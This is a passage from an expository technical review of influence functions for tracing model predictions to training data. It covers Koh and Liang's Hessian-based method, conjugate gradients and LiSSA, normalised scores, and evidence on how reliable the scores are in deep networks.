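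The neural tangent kernel uses the gradient of the network's output in place of the gradient of the loss. For a network with a single output, the chain rule makes the loss gradient equal to the output gradient times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The dot product of two examples' loss gradients is therefore their tangent kernel, computed at the trained parameters, times the loss derivative for each example. This derivative is zero for an example that the model fits perfectly, so the example has no influence even if it is very similar to the query under the tangent kernel.

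The Fisher kernel is the similarity measure closest to the influence function. A language model's loss is a negative log-probability, so its gradient differs from the gradient of the log-probability only in sign, and the signs cancel when two gradients are multiplied. But the Fisher kernel uses the Fisher information, which averages over answers drawn from the model's own predictions, instead of the Hessian, which uses the answers in the training data. The two matrices nearly agree if the model's predictions match the true distribution, and Barshan and colleagues found that using either one retrieves similar examples in practice.

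### Ones and sevens

Koh and Liang showed what goes wrong without the Hessian in a model simple enough to inspect. They trained a logistic regression to tell ones from sevens in MNIST. If $x$ is the list of an image's pixel values, $y$ is its label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, the influence of a training image on a test image is

$$y_q\,y_m\;p_q\,p_m\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x_m.$$

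Without $H^{-1}$, the last factor is the plain inner product $x_q^\top x_m$. Pixel values are never negative, so neither is this product, and the labels alone determine the sign of the score. Every training image of a seven then appears to help the model recognise a test seven, and every training image of a one appears to hurt. Under the full score, however, many of the training sevens were harmful. One was so different from the test image, by the model's measure of similarity, that training on it made the model less confident that the test image was a seven.

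Two pixels are enough to show how the inverse Hessian can flip the sign. Let the test image be (1, 0.2) and a training image with the same label (0.2, 1). Their inner product is 0.4, which suggests that the training image helps. Suppose, though, that the two pixels usually light up together in the training data, so that the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The curvature is 1.8 in the direction where both pixels brighten and 0.2 in the direction where one brightens as the other fades. The two images agree in total brightness, which contributes 0.72 to their inner product, but differ in which pixel is brighter, which contributes −0.32. Dividing each contribution by its curvature gives 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2. The division shrinks the contribution from the shared brightness, which is common to nearly all the data, and enlarges the contribution from the difference.

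Koh and Liang also tried leaving out $p_m$, the probability of the wrong label on the training image. This greatly overstated the influence of images that the model already classified with confidence. In these comparisons they used the full influence score as the reference instead of retraining the model, but for logistic regression on all ten digits they found that the score closely matched the effect of actually removing training images.

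Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar advantage from correcting for curvature in small GPT-2-style language models. They chose queries that depended on a grammatical construction or a fact, and checked whether the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained it. Ranking by gradient similarity alone consistently did worse than two methods that correct for curvature in different ways. However, they also cite work on fine-tuned models in which the correction often made little difference.

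### Normalised scores

An inner product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle between them. A mislabelled image can have such a long gradient that it ranks first for many unrelated queries. In the logistic regression on MNIST, Barshan and colleagues found that only 2,704 training images ranked first for at least one of the 10,000 test images. The model gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.17, so most were outliers or mistakes.

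Barshan and colleagues' remedy, RelatIF, limits how much the reweighted example may change the model as a whole. Among changes of weight within that limit, they looked for the one with the largest effect on the query. If the limit applies to the distance that the parameters move, the answer is to divide the influence score by the length of $H^{-1}g_m$. If it applies to the expected squared change in the model's losses, one divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself:

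$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z_m,z_q)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z_m,z_m)}}.$$

The denominator is the length of the training example's whitened gradient. The length of the query's whitened gradient is the same for every training example, so this score ranks training examples by the cosine of the angle between their whitened gradients and the query's. In the valley example, B's score is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. A training example with the gradient (0, 20) has ten times B's influence, but its normalised score is also 1.

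With this version, the number of different top-ranked images rose to 8,776 and their average probability to 0.94. In another test, the query was the surname Vasyukov, which a small network had classified as Russian. Plain influence returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai, whereas RelatIF returned Russian names ending in "kov".

Normalising discards the size of the effect, so the score no longer estimates what would happen if the example were removed. Barshan and colleagues took 100 test images, removed the top-ranked training image for each, and retrained the logistic regression every time. The loss on the test image changed by an average of 0.0106 when ranking by plain influence and 0.0086 when ranking by the normalised score, a difference within the margin of error. The total change across the training set was about thirteen times larger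 for plain influence. In this case, normalising therefore lost little accuracy and removed most of the side effects. It would be a poor choice for finding mislabelled data, where the aim is to see the examples that distort many predictions at once.

Normalising gradients can also favour sentence fragments in text. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to unit length, following TrackStar, a method for searching pretraining corpora. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences for factual queries were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the sentence contains little else.

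A normalised ranking can still find text that matters for training. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the self-influence version on small language models and 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction itself, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also fell more than when they chose the sentences with BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The experiment was designed to study grammar, though, and doesn't settle whether the plain score would have worked better.

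### The symmetry objection

A kernel is symmetric, so if training on text $a$ makes text $b$ more probable, training on $b$ must make $a$ more probable to the same degree. This seems wrong for learning. A model should learn more about elephants from reading that all mammals have hearts than it learns about all mammals from a sentence about elephants. It should also learn more about a blurred photograph from a clear one than about the clear one from the blurred one.

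Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured such effects directly. They fine-tuned a model on one example, recorded how the loss on the others changed, and repeated this for every example. In a small image network that had learned to classify clothing and was then fine-tuned on single handwritten digits, the effects were roughly symmetric. The network learned as much from noisy digits as from clean ones, which Matelsky and colleagues regard as a defect.

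They then taught Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, made-up facts that it could not already know, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". The effects were generally asymmetric, but the asymmetry didn't follow the logic of the sentences. Training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" made "C is bigger than A" as likely as "A is bigger than C". Matelsky and colleagues also report that the effects of fine-tuning tended to be more symmetric than those of putting the same sentences in the prompt, so the asymmetry seems to be a matter of degree.

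The influence formula gives only the rate of change for a very small change in weight, so these measurements don't contradict it. Real removals have asymmetric effects even in the regression on (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The formula predicts that removing (3, 6) lowers the loss on (2, 2) by as much as removing (2, 2) lowers the loss on (3, 6), but the true reductions are 0.827 and 0.529 respectively.

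The same thing happens in fine-tuning. If one takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ on example $a$, the change in the loss on example $b$ is

$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_a^\top g_b+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g_a^\top H_b\,g_a,$$

where $H_b$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on $b$ alone. The first term stays the same if $a$ and $b$ trade places, but the second doesn't. Plain gradient descent can therefore produce asymmetry only when the step is large enough for the second term to matter. Halving the step would halve the symmetric part and cut the leading asymmetric part to a quarter, which would be a direct way to check this explanation in Phi-3. Optimisers that rescale each gradient before taking the step can produce asymmetry even in the first term.

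Many of the scores that researchers report aren't symmetric. Dividing by the training example's self-influence but not the query's breaks the symmetry, and so does measuring the effect on a network's output instead of its loss. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, write that effect as a symmetric kernel times a weight that belongs to the training example alone. A training example that the model fits perfectly has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output for any other example, though other examples can still affect its own. Grosse and colleagues also break the symmetry by counting only the completion in a query's loss, which gives the same text different gradients as a query and as a training example.

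The Phi-3 results count against reading a high score as a sign that one text logically supports another. They also cast doubt on using any symmetric score to predict what a language model will learn from a single fine-tuning example. It is harder to say how far off those predictions would be, because Matelsky and colleagues measured the effects of fine-tuning but did not compare them, pair by pair, with influence scores computed from the Hessian.

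## Koh and Liang's method for neural networks

By 2017 statisticians had known the influence formula for decades. Computing it directly requires forming and inverting the whole Hessian, which takes on the order of $Nd^2+d^3$ operations for $N$ training examples and $d$ parameters. With a million parameters, the second term alone is $10^{18}$. Koh and Liang avoided both steps by combining existing algorithms. They also tested whether the scores still matched the results of retraining for models that violate the derivation's assumptions.

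### One solve per query

If one reads the formula $g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m$ from right to left, each training gradient $g_m$ has to go through the inverse Hessian separately. For a data set of 55,000 images, that means solving 55,000 large systems of equations. Koh and Liang start from the query instead. Because the Hessian is symmetric, they can compute

$$s_q=H^{-1}g_q$$

once and then score every training example as $s_q^\top g_m$, which needs only that example's gradient and a dot product. In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, the query gradient (3, 1) gives $s_q=(0.03,\,1)$. Its dot products with the training gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) are 0.06 and 2, the same scores as before.

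The vector $s_q$ is an inverse-Hessian-vector product, and computing it is the most computationally intensive step. Koh and Liang used two methods to compute it, both of which require only a way to multiply the Hessian by a vector.

### Multiplying by a matrix that nobody stores

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to do this for about the cost of a gradient. Since the Hessian measures how the gradient changes, one can find $Hv$ for any vector $v$ by computing the gradient twice, the second time after a small step $r$ along $v$:

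$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla J(\theta+rv)-\nabla J(\theta)}{r}.$$

In the valley $50a^2+\tfrac12b^2$, the gradient is $(100a,\,b)$. A step of $rv$ from the bottom, with $v=(1,\,1)$, changes the gradient from $(0,\,0)$ to $(100r,\,r)$. Dividing this change by $r$ gives $Hv=(100,\,1)$ without writing out the Hessian $H$.

This runs into rounding errors. If $r$ is tiny, the computer subtracts two nearly identical gradients and loses most of the digits, but a larger $r$ makes the approximation worse. Pearlmutter's method computes the limit $r\to0$ exactly. Alongside each quantity in the gradient calculation, it uses the ordinary rules of differentiation to compute how fast that quantity changes as the parameters start to move along $v$. For example, where the calculation multiplies $x$ by $y$, the product's rate of change is $x'y+xy'$. Computing the quantities and their rates together gives $Hv$ for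 one training example in time and memory proportional to $d$ instead of $d^2$.

### Conjugate gradients

Finding $s_q$ means solving $Hs=g_q$. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the solution is also the lowest point of the quadratic

$$Q(s)=\tfrac12\,s^\top Hs-g_q^\top s,$$

because the gradient of $Q$ is $Hs-g_q$. So instead of inverting a matrix, one can walk downhill. The simplest way is steepest descent, which goes straight downhill to the lowest point on that line and then picks a new direction. Shewchuk (1994), in *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method Without the Agonizing Pain*, shows why this is slow: every turn is a right angle, so the path zigzags.

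The conjugate gradient method chooses its directions so that $u_i^\top Hu_j=0$ for any two of them. A step along a new direction then leaves the minimisation along the earlier ones intact. The procedure is:

1. Start at $s=0$ with the residual $\rho=g_q-Hs$, which points downhill, and use it as the first direction $u$.
2. Compute $Hu$ and move $s$ along $u$ by the multiple $\rho^\top\rho\,/\,u^\top Hu$, which leads to the lowest point on the line.
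3. Subtract the same multiple of $Hu$ from the residual.
4. Take as the next direction the new residual plus $\beta$ times the old direction, where $\beta$ is the new squared length of the residual divided by the old one. Return to step 2.

For the valley and the query gradient (3, 1), the correct answer is (0.03, 1).

| Step | Steepest descent | Conjugate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.033, 0.011) | (0.033, 0.011) |
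| 2 | (0.003, 0.102) | (0.030, 1.000) |

The first step brings the steep coordinate close to its correct value and barely changes the flat one. In the second step, steepest descent undoes most of that progress while improving the flat coordinate only slightly, whereas conjugate gradients reaches the minimum.

Each step requires one Hessian-vector product. In exact arithmetic the method needs at most $d$ steps, and Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, notes that it makes significant progress much earlier. Each product requires a pass over all $N$ training examples. Martens warns against avoiding this by using a fresh random sample at every step, because the directions only stay conjugate if the matrix stays the same throughout the run. The method also needs positive curvature. If the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, $Q$ has no minimum, so Koh and Liang add damping.

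### LiSSA

For large data sets, Koh and Liang turned to a method that can use a new sample at each step. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had developed LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm) to speed up Newton's method on convex problems. It uses the matrix version of the geometric series,

$$H^{-1}=I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$$

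Multiplying by $g_q$ and collecting terms gives a recursion in which every step adds one more term of the series:

$$s_0=g_q,\qquad s_j=g_q+(I-H)\,s_{j-1}.$$

For a single parameter with a Hessian of 0.5 and a query gradient of 1, the answer is 2. The recursion gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and the error halves each time. With a Hessian of 0.01, the error shrinks by only 1% per step, so the recursion needs about 460 steps to get within 1% of the answer.

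With a Hessian of 3, the recursion gives 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, moving further from the correct answer of 1/3. The series converges only if the curvature isn't too large, so one multiplies the Hessian by a small constant $\eta$, runs the recursion, and multiplies the result by $\eta$. With $\eta=0.2$, the estimates 1, 1.4, 1.56 approach 1.667, which multiplied by 0.2 gives 1/3. But making $\eta$ small enough for the steepest direction slows convergence in the flattest. In the valley, $\eta=0.01$ reduces the curvature along the floor to 0.01, and LiSSA then needs about 460 steps, whereas conjugate gradients needed two. Koh and Liang could sometimes work out a safe scale in advance, as for linear models with bounded inputs. Otherwise they tuned it until the series converged.

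LiSSA takes little compute because each step replaces $H$ with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example. Suppose that half of the examples have a curvature of 0.2 and half 0.8, which again averages 0.5. After two steps, a run ends at 1.24, 1.36, 1.96 or 2.44, depending on the draws. These results are equally likely and average 1.75, the same value as the full recursion gives. With more steps the average approaches 2, but any single run keeps fluctuating around it. Koh and Liang therefore repeat the recursion with fresh draws and average the results. Ten repeats reduce the typical random error by a factor of about three, but they don't reduce the error from stopping too early.

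With $r$ repeats of $t$ steps, scoring the whole training set for one query takes on the order of $Nd+rtd$ operations. Agarwal and colleagues had dealt with linear and logistic regression and similar models, where multiplying by one example's Hessian is trivial. Koh and Liang used Pearlmutter's algorithm for this multiplication, which let them run the recursion on neural networks. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, the number of repeats needed grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures, but in their experiments a small number was enough, often just one.

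When each step uses one example, a safe average curvature is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues assume that no single example has a curvature above 1 in any direction. Suppose one example in a hundred has a curvature of 50 and the rest have none. The average is still 0.5, and the expected estimates are still 1, 1.5 and 1.75. But a run that draws the unusual example multiplies its current estimate by −49, so the spread between runs grows without limit.

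Averaging a batch of examples at each step reduces this problem. Klochkov and Liu calculated that, for the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the batch size should be at least about twice the ratio of the sum of the eigenvalues to the largest eigenvalue. The three language models they measured needed 30 to 200 tokens, which a single training text can supply. With a damping of 5, they recommend at least 500 steps for OPT 1.3B and 2,000 for Mistral 7B. Less damping requires more steps. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* also puts the usual number of steps in the thousands, with each step taking at least as much compute as a gradient.

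This computation gives $s_q$ for only one query, so people have looked for other ways to compute it. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (Rahimi, 2026) describes an exact algorithm for the same system of equations, with time and storage that grow linearly in the number of layers. Earlier, for large language models, Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian by a matrix that is easier to invert.

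### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang first checked the method on a logistic regression that classified all ten MNIST digits. It had 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of a pixel and a digit, and 55,000 training images. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest scores in either direction, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the real ones when they computed $s_q$ by conjugate gradients. LiSSA was also accurate with 10 repeats of 5,000 steps, a total of 50,000 draws, which is fewer than the number of training images. A single repeat was noisier but could still identify the most influential images.

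The formula should work well here because the loss is convex and, with seven times as many examples as parameters, the average leverage is at most about 0.14.

The second model was a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Koh and Liang limited it to 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST training data because they had to retrain it many times. It hadn't converged after 500,000 training steps, and another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the predicted and real changes in loss was 0.86.

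Koh and Liang explain why the scores can still be informative when training stops early. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient of the average training loss, which is no longer zero. If one adds weight $\epsilon$ to a training example and takes a Newton step, the parameters move by approximately

$$-H^{-1}\bar g-\epsilon H^{-1}g_m.$$

The first term is the progress the model would have made anyway, and is the same for every reweighted example. Only the second term, the influence estimate, differs between examples. A constant shift in all the real changes doesn't affect a correlation, so the correlation of 0.86 fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the formula gives the right sizes.

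After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random ones. The network therefore probably stayed near the solution it had already found, which is the only region the influence formula describes. This means the experiment supports the formula as a prediction of local adjustments in one very small network. Agreement was poorer in later experiments on deeper and wider networks.

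The third test used a loss that lacks a second derivative at one point. A support vector machine is a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is zero when an example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line otherwise. Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine to tell images of ones from images of sevens. They set the missing second derivative at the kink, where the two parts of the loss meet, to zero. The formula then greatly overestimated the effects of removing images. Along the straight line, the derivatives are the same however close an example is to the kink, so the formula doesn't account for the change in slope when the model moves past it.

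They fixed this by computing influence with a smoothed version of the loss,

$$t\log\left(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\right),$$

where $s$ measures how far the example lies on the correct side and a smaller $t$ gives a sharper bend. They kept the same trained model and still compared the predictions with retraining on the original hinge loss. The correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.95 for $t=0.001$ and 0.91 for $t=0.1$. Many neural networks contain similar kinks, and Koh and Liang suggest smoothing those too when computing influence. However, they only tested the idea on this linear model.

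### Finding the data behind a model's mistakes

In one application, Koh and Liang used logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They had records of about 20,000 patients, with 127 features each. Only 24 were children under 10, of whom three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

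The influence scores revealed the problem, but the coefficients did not, since 14 other features had larger ones than the feature marking a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The one who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative ones. These four were the only training patients with that feature, so their leverage was probably high and the formula may well have understated their effect. The gap was so large that this would hardly change the ranking.

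They also used influence to look for wrong labels among 4,147 training emails, after flipping the "spam" or "not spam" label on a random 10% of them. Without using any test data, they ranked the emails by their influence on themselves, $g_m^\top H^{-1}g_m$, and simulated a person checking them in that order. This repaired the data with fewer checks than choosing emails at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss. The loss depends only on how badly the model predicts the label, while self-influence also depends on how unusual the email's words are, and therefore how much the email can distort the model. It's less clear how well this works on real labelling errors, which people may make mostly on ambiguous emails.

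The last comparison involved two models trained to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. One was a support vector machine that compared images by their raw pixels, and the other was Inception v3, a large image network, with every layer frozen except the top one. Both correctly classified a test image of a clownfish. For the support vector machine, training images had less influence the further they were from the test image in pixels, and nearby fish mostly helped the classification while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful training images showed that it had learned the distinctive look of clownfish, and the most helpful images also included some dogs that the model represented very differently from the test image. Koh and Liang also used the frozen network to show that someone who can slightly alter training images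 could use influence to change a model's predictions.

Training only the top layer of Inception is the same as fitting a logistic regression to fixed features, so the loss is also convex. The convolutional network with 2,616 parameters was the only model in the paper with more than one trained layer.

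## Where the assumptions fail in deep networks

Deep networks rarely meet the conditions behind the influence formula. The scores can still be informative when these conditions fail, as they were for Koh and Liang's small convolutional network. But the failure can also leave the formula without a definite answer, as a network with two parameters shows.

### Many equally good minima

The network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Its only training example has input 1 and target output 1, so the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Suppose training ends at $a=b=1$, where the loss is zero. The loss is also zero at (2, ½), (½, 2) and every other point on the curve $ab=1$. Larger networks have many more ways to change their weights without changing the loss. For example, many use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling the weights going into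 such a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

At (1, 1) the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with a curvature of 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), the direction of the curve of minima. A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, so the influence score is undefined. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from this problem.

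Damping gives a number anyway. Take a new example with the gradient (1, 0), which has equal components along the two directions. With damping $\lambda$, its influence on itself is

$$\frac{1/2}{2+\lambda}+\frac{1/2}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 50 for $\lambda=0.01$ and about 5 for $\lambda=0.1$. The score grows without limit as the damping is reduced, whereas in the long narrow valley the scores approached a definite undamped value. The analyst's choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines the score, and it can also change the ranking. An example with the gradient (3, 3) has a self-influence of about 9 at either setting, so it ranks below the first example when $\lambda=0.01$ and above it when $\lambda=0.1$.

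We can't find the right constant by retraining. Suppose the new example's loss is $(a-\tfrac12)^2$, which has the gradient (1, 0) at the trained parameters. If we add it to the training loss with any positive weight, the only minimum is at (½, 2), where both losses are zero. A weight of one in a million therefore moves the minimum as far as a weight of 1, and the minimum's rate of change at zero weight is infinite. A training run of ordinary length would stop before reaching the minimum, at a point that depends on the run's length.

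Kreer and colleagues point out that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2$, which pulls the parameters back towards their trained values. The damped score therefore describes a model that isn't free to move along the curve. Bae and colleagues (2022) built on this idea when they asked what influence scores estimate, if not the effect of retraining.

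Weight decay also adds curvature, but it does so by adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters to the loss that training minimises. If the penalty is $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ with $\mu=0.05$, training converges to $a=b\approx0.97$ (or the same point with both signs flipped), where the curvatures are 1.9 and 0.1. An example with the gradient (1, 0) then has a self-influence of about 5 without any damping.

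Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian. They run a random walk around the trained parameters, record the losses on the training example and the query, and use the covariance of the two losses to measure influence. This works even if the loss is flat in some directions. But they still need a pull towards the trained parameters to keep the walk nearby, and they acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the strength of that pull.

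### Stopping short of a minimum

If training stops slightly off the curve of minima, the flat direction may have positive or negative curvature. The curvature along (1, −1) is 0.19 at (0.9, 0.9) and −0.21 at (1.1, 1.1). An example with the gradient (1, 0) has an undamped self-influence of 3.0 at the first point and −2.2 at the second. The negative value implies that training on the example would raise the loss on that example. The formula gives the step to the point where the slope is zero, which is a maximum in a direction with negative curvature, so the predicted step goes the wrong way.

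A little damping can make this worse. At (1.1, 1.1), damping of 0.20 leaves a curvature of −0.01 in that direction and a score of about −50, while damping of 0.22 gives a score of about +50. The damping constant must be comfortably larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. The Gauss-Newton Hessian prevents the change of sign, but its curvature along (1, −1) is exactly zero at both points, so the damping again determines the score.

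### How the scores did on larger networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much these problems matter in practice. They started with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers from three species, and networks so small that they could compute and invert the exact Hessian. After training, they removed one flower at a time and continued training from the existing parameters, as Koh and Liang had done. The query was the test flower with the highest loss. They compared the scores with the real changes using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

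With one hidden layer of five units and weight decay, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, and the correlation was only 0.51 even with damping of 0.001. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation also fell considerably in networks with eight layers. Deeper networks had a higher maximum curvature. In one such network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and improved the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

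Two other possible causes of error seem less important on the Iris dataset. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with LiSSA, a random sampling method, lowered the correlations only slightly. The network that reached a correlation of 0.97 used activation functions with a kink, so estimates can be accurate even when some second derivatives don't exist.

Basu and colleagues then moved to MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network they picked two queries, the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 training images that scored highest for that query. The networks ranged from Koh and Liang's small convolutional network to ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. These are the Spearman correlations (WD = weight decay):

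| Network | MNIST, highest loss, WD | MNIST, median loss, WD | MNIST, highest loss, no WD | CIFAR-10, highest loss, WD | CIFAR-10, median loss, WD | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no WD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
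| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the scores were reliable only for the smallest network, and only with weight decay. The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10, where three of the five networks did better without weight decay. Basu and colleagues suggest that networks of similar depth had less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, but say that the precise reasons are hard to establish. Each figure comes from one query and 40 images, so the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.26 could easily be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. The overall decline from small networks to large ones is much clearer than any difference between neighbouring rows.

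On a tenth of MNIST, the small network's scores were accurate for the most influential training images but much less accurate for those at the 30th percentile of influence. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.11 across eight queries. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation for ResNet-50 was below 0.15 for both queries tested.

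### Was the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. However, they computed influence for and retrained only the last layer, whereas Basu and colleagues had used the exact Hessian of the whole network. Retraining only the last layer is close to logistic regression, so their test leaves out much of what makes depth a problem.

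Epifano and colleagues reproduced the failure on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST and fell sharply for larger networks. They argue that the problem may lie more with the test than with the scores.

One criticism concerns Spearman correlation. In the example given, two networks both reach about 0.85, although the estimates follow the true changes closely in one and deviate widely in the other. The criticism is fair, but the measure is too generous in this example, so the example doesn't help explain why the large networks score so low.

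The more serious objection is that, after removing an example, both groups continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. On Iris the query's loss settled smoothly, but on MNIST it made sharp jumps. Epifano and colleagues take these as a sign that the network had left its original minimum, after which the formula no longer applies. Basu and colleagues had checked the shortcut and found that retraining from random parameters gave similar correlations, so it isn't clear how far this objection applies. Epifano and colleagues conclude that the low correlations don't prove the scores wrong, though by the same reasoning the experiments don't show that the scores are right.

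### Retraining noise

Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds usually end with different parameters and somewhat different losses on any query. If this difference in loss exceeds the effect of one training example, comparing a single run with the example to a single run without it mostly measures the effect of the random choices.

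The effect of one example tends to shrink as the data set grows. Epifano and colleagues give an example's weight in the average loss as about 0.007 for Iris and 0.00002 for MNIST. The noise between seeds may not shrink at the same rate. Suppose that removing an example changes the query's loss by 0.001, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would require training 3,200 models with the example and 3,200 without it. An effect half as large would require four times as many models.

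Noise also limits how well any method can appear to do. If the measured effects contain independent noise, even a perfect set of scores has an expected Pearson correlation with them of only about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/\sigma_{\text{effect}}^2}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{effect}}$ is the spread of the true effects across examples and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the spread of the noise. When the noise has three times the variance of the effects, the limit is 0.5. A correlation of 0.2 could therefore mean bad scores, or perfect scores and a variance ratio of 24.

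Basu and colleagues had this problem on ImageNet, where the results of retraining varied a lot. They suspected that the original model hadn't fully converged, so they trained it for two more passes through the data without removing anything. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. A shift that is the same in every retraining run doesn't affect a correlation, so these changes don't by themselves explain the poor result. But they show how far a query's loss can move for reasons unrelated to any one image. The model wasn't unusually undertrained, since its gradient norm was similar to that of a standard pretrained ResNet-50 (20.2 against 15.9).

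The problem seems milder in smaller networks. When Basu and colleagues trained the small convolutional network and LeNet from several random starting points, the correlations between influence scores and the results of retraining varied little.

Researchers can average over several training runs, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) did with five seeds for a small network in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. They can also choose a measure that is less sensitive to noise, such as the Banzhaf value, which averages an example's contribution over many subsets of the data instead of measuring it once against the full set. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) uses it for the related task of valuing training data by its effect on a model's overall performance, where random training can make the values and rankings inconsistent. With randomly trained models, the Banzhaf value was better than leave-one-out at finding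 bad data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) treat the outcome of training as a probability distribution instead of a single model.

### Groups of examples

Removing many examples at once should have an effect large enough to stand out from the noise, and Basu and colleagues recommend this for large models. But the usual estimate of a group's effect is the sum of its members' scores, which assumes that each example's effect is the same whether or not the others are present.

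For logistic regression, the sum of individual influences still ranks groups well. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make it fail by grouping similar examples, such as those with close feature values or with large influence scores of the same sign. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups, each with between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The Spearman correlations between the summed influences and the effects measured by retraining were between 0.89 and 0.99.

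They also looked at groups that arise naturally. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers. The summed influence scores for each worker's examples correlated at 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of removing them. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict their influence.

Good rankings aren't guaranteed, however. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the summed influence had the opposite sign from a Newton step, which was close to retraining in most of their experiments. They left open whether the correlation would hold for neural networks. It did not hold in preliminary tests by Basu and colleagues, where the group correlations for ResNet-18 ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. If larger groups do produce a clearer signal, noise alone can't explain these low correlations.

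Duplicates show how a sum goes wrong. If a fact appears in a thousand training texts, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, while removing all of them may erase the fact from the model. Hu and colleagues work this out exactly for linear regression. If the data contain $c$ copies of a point with leverage $h$ each, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

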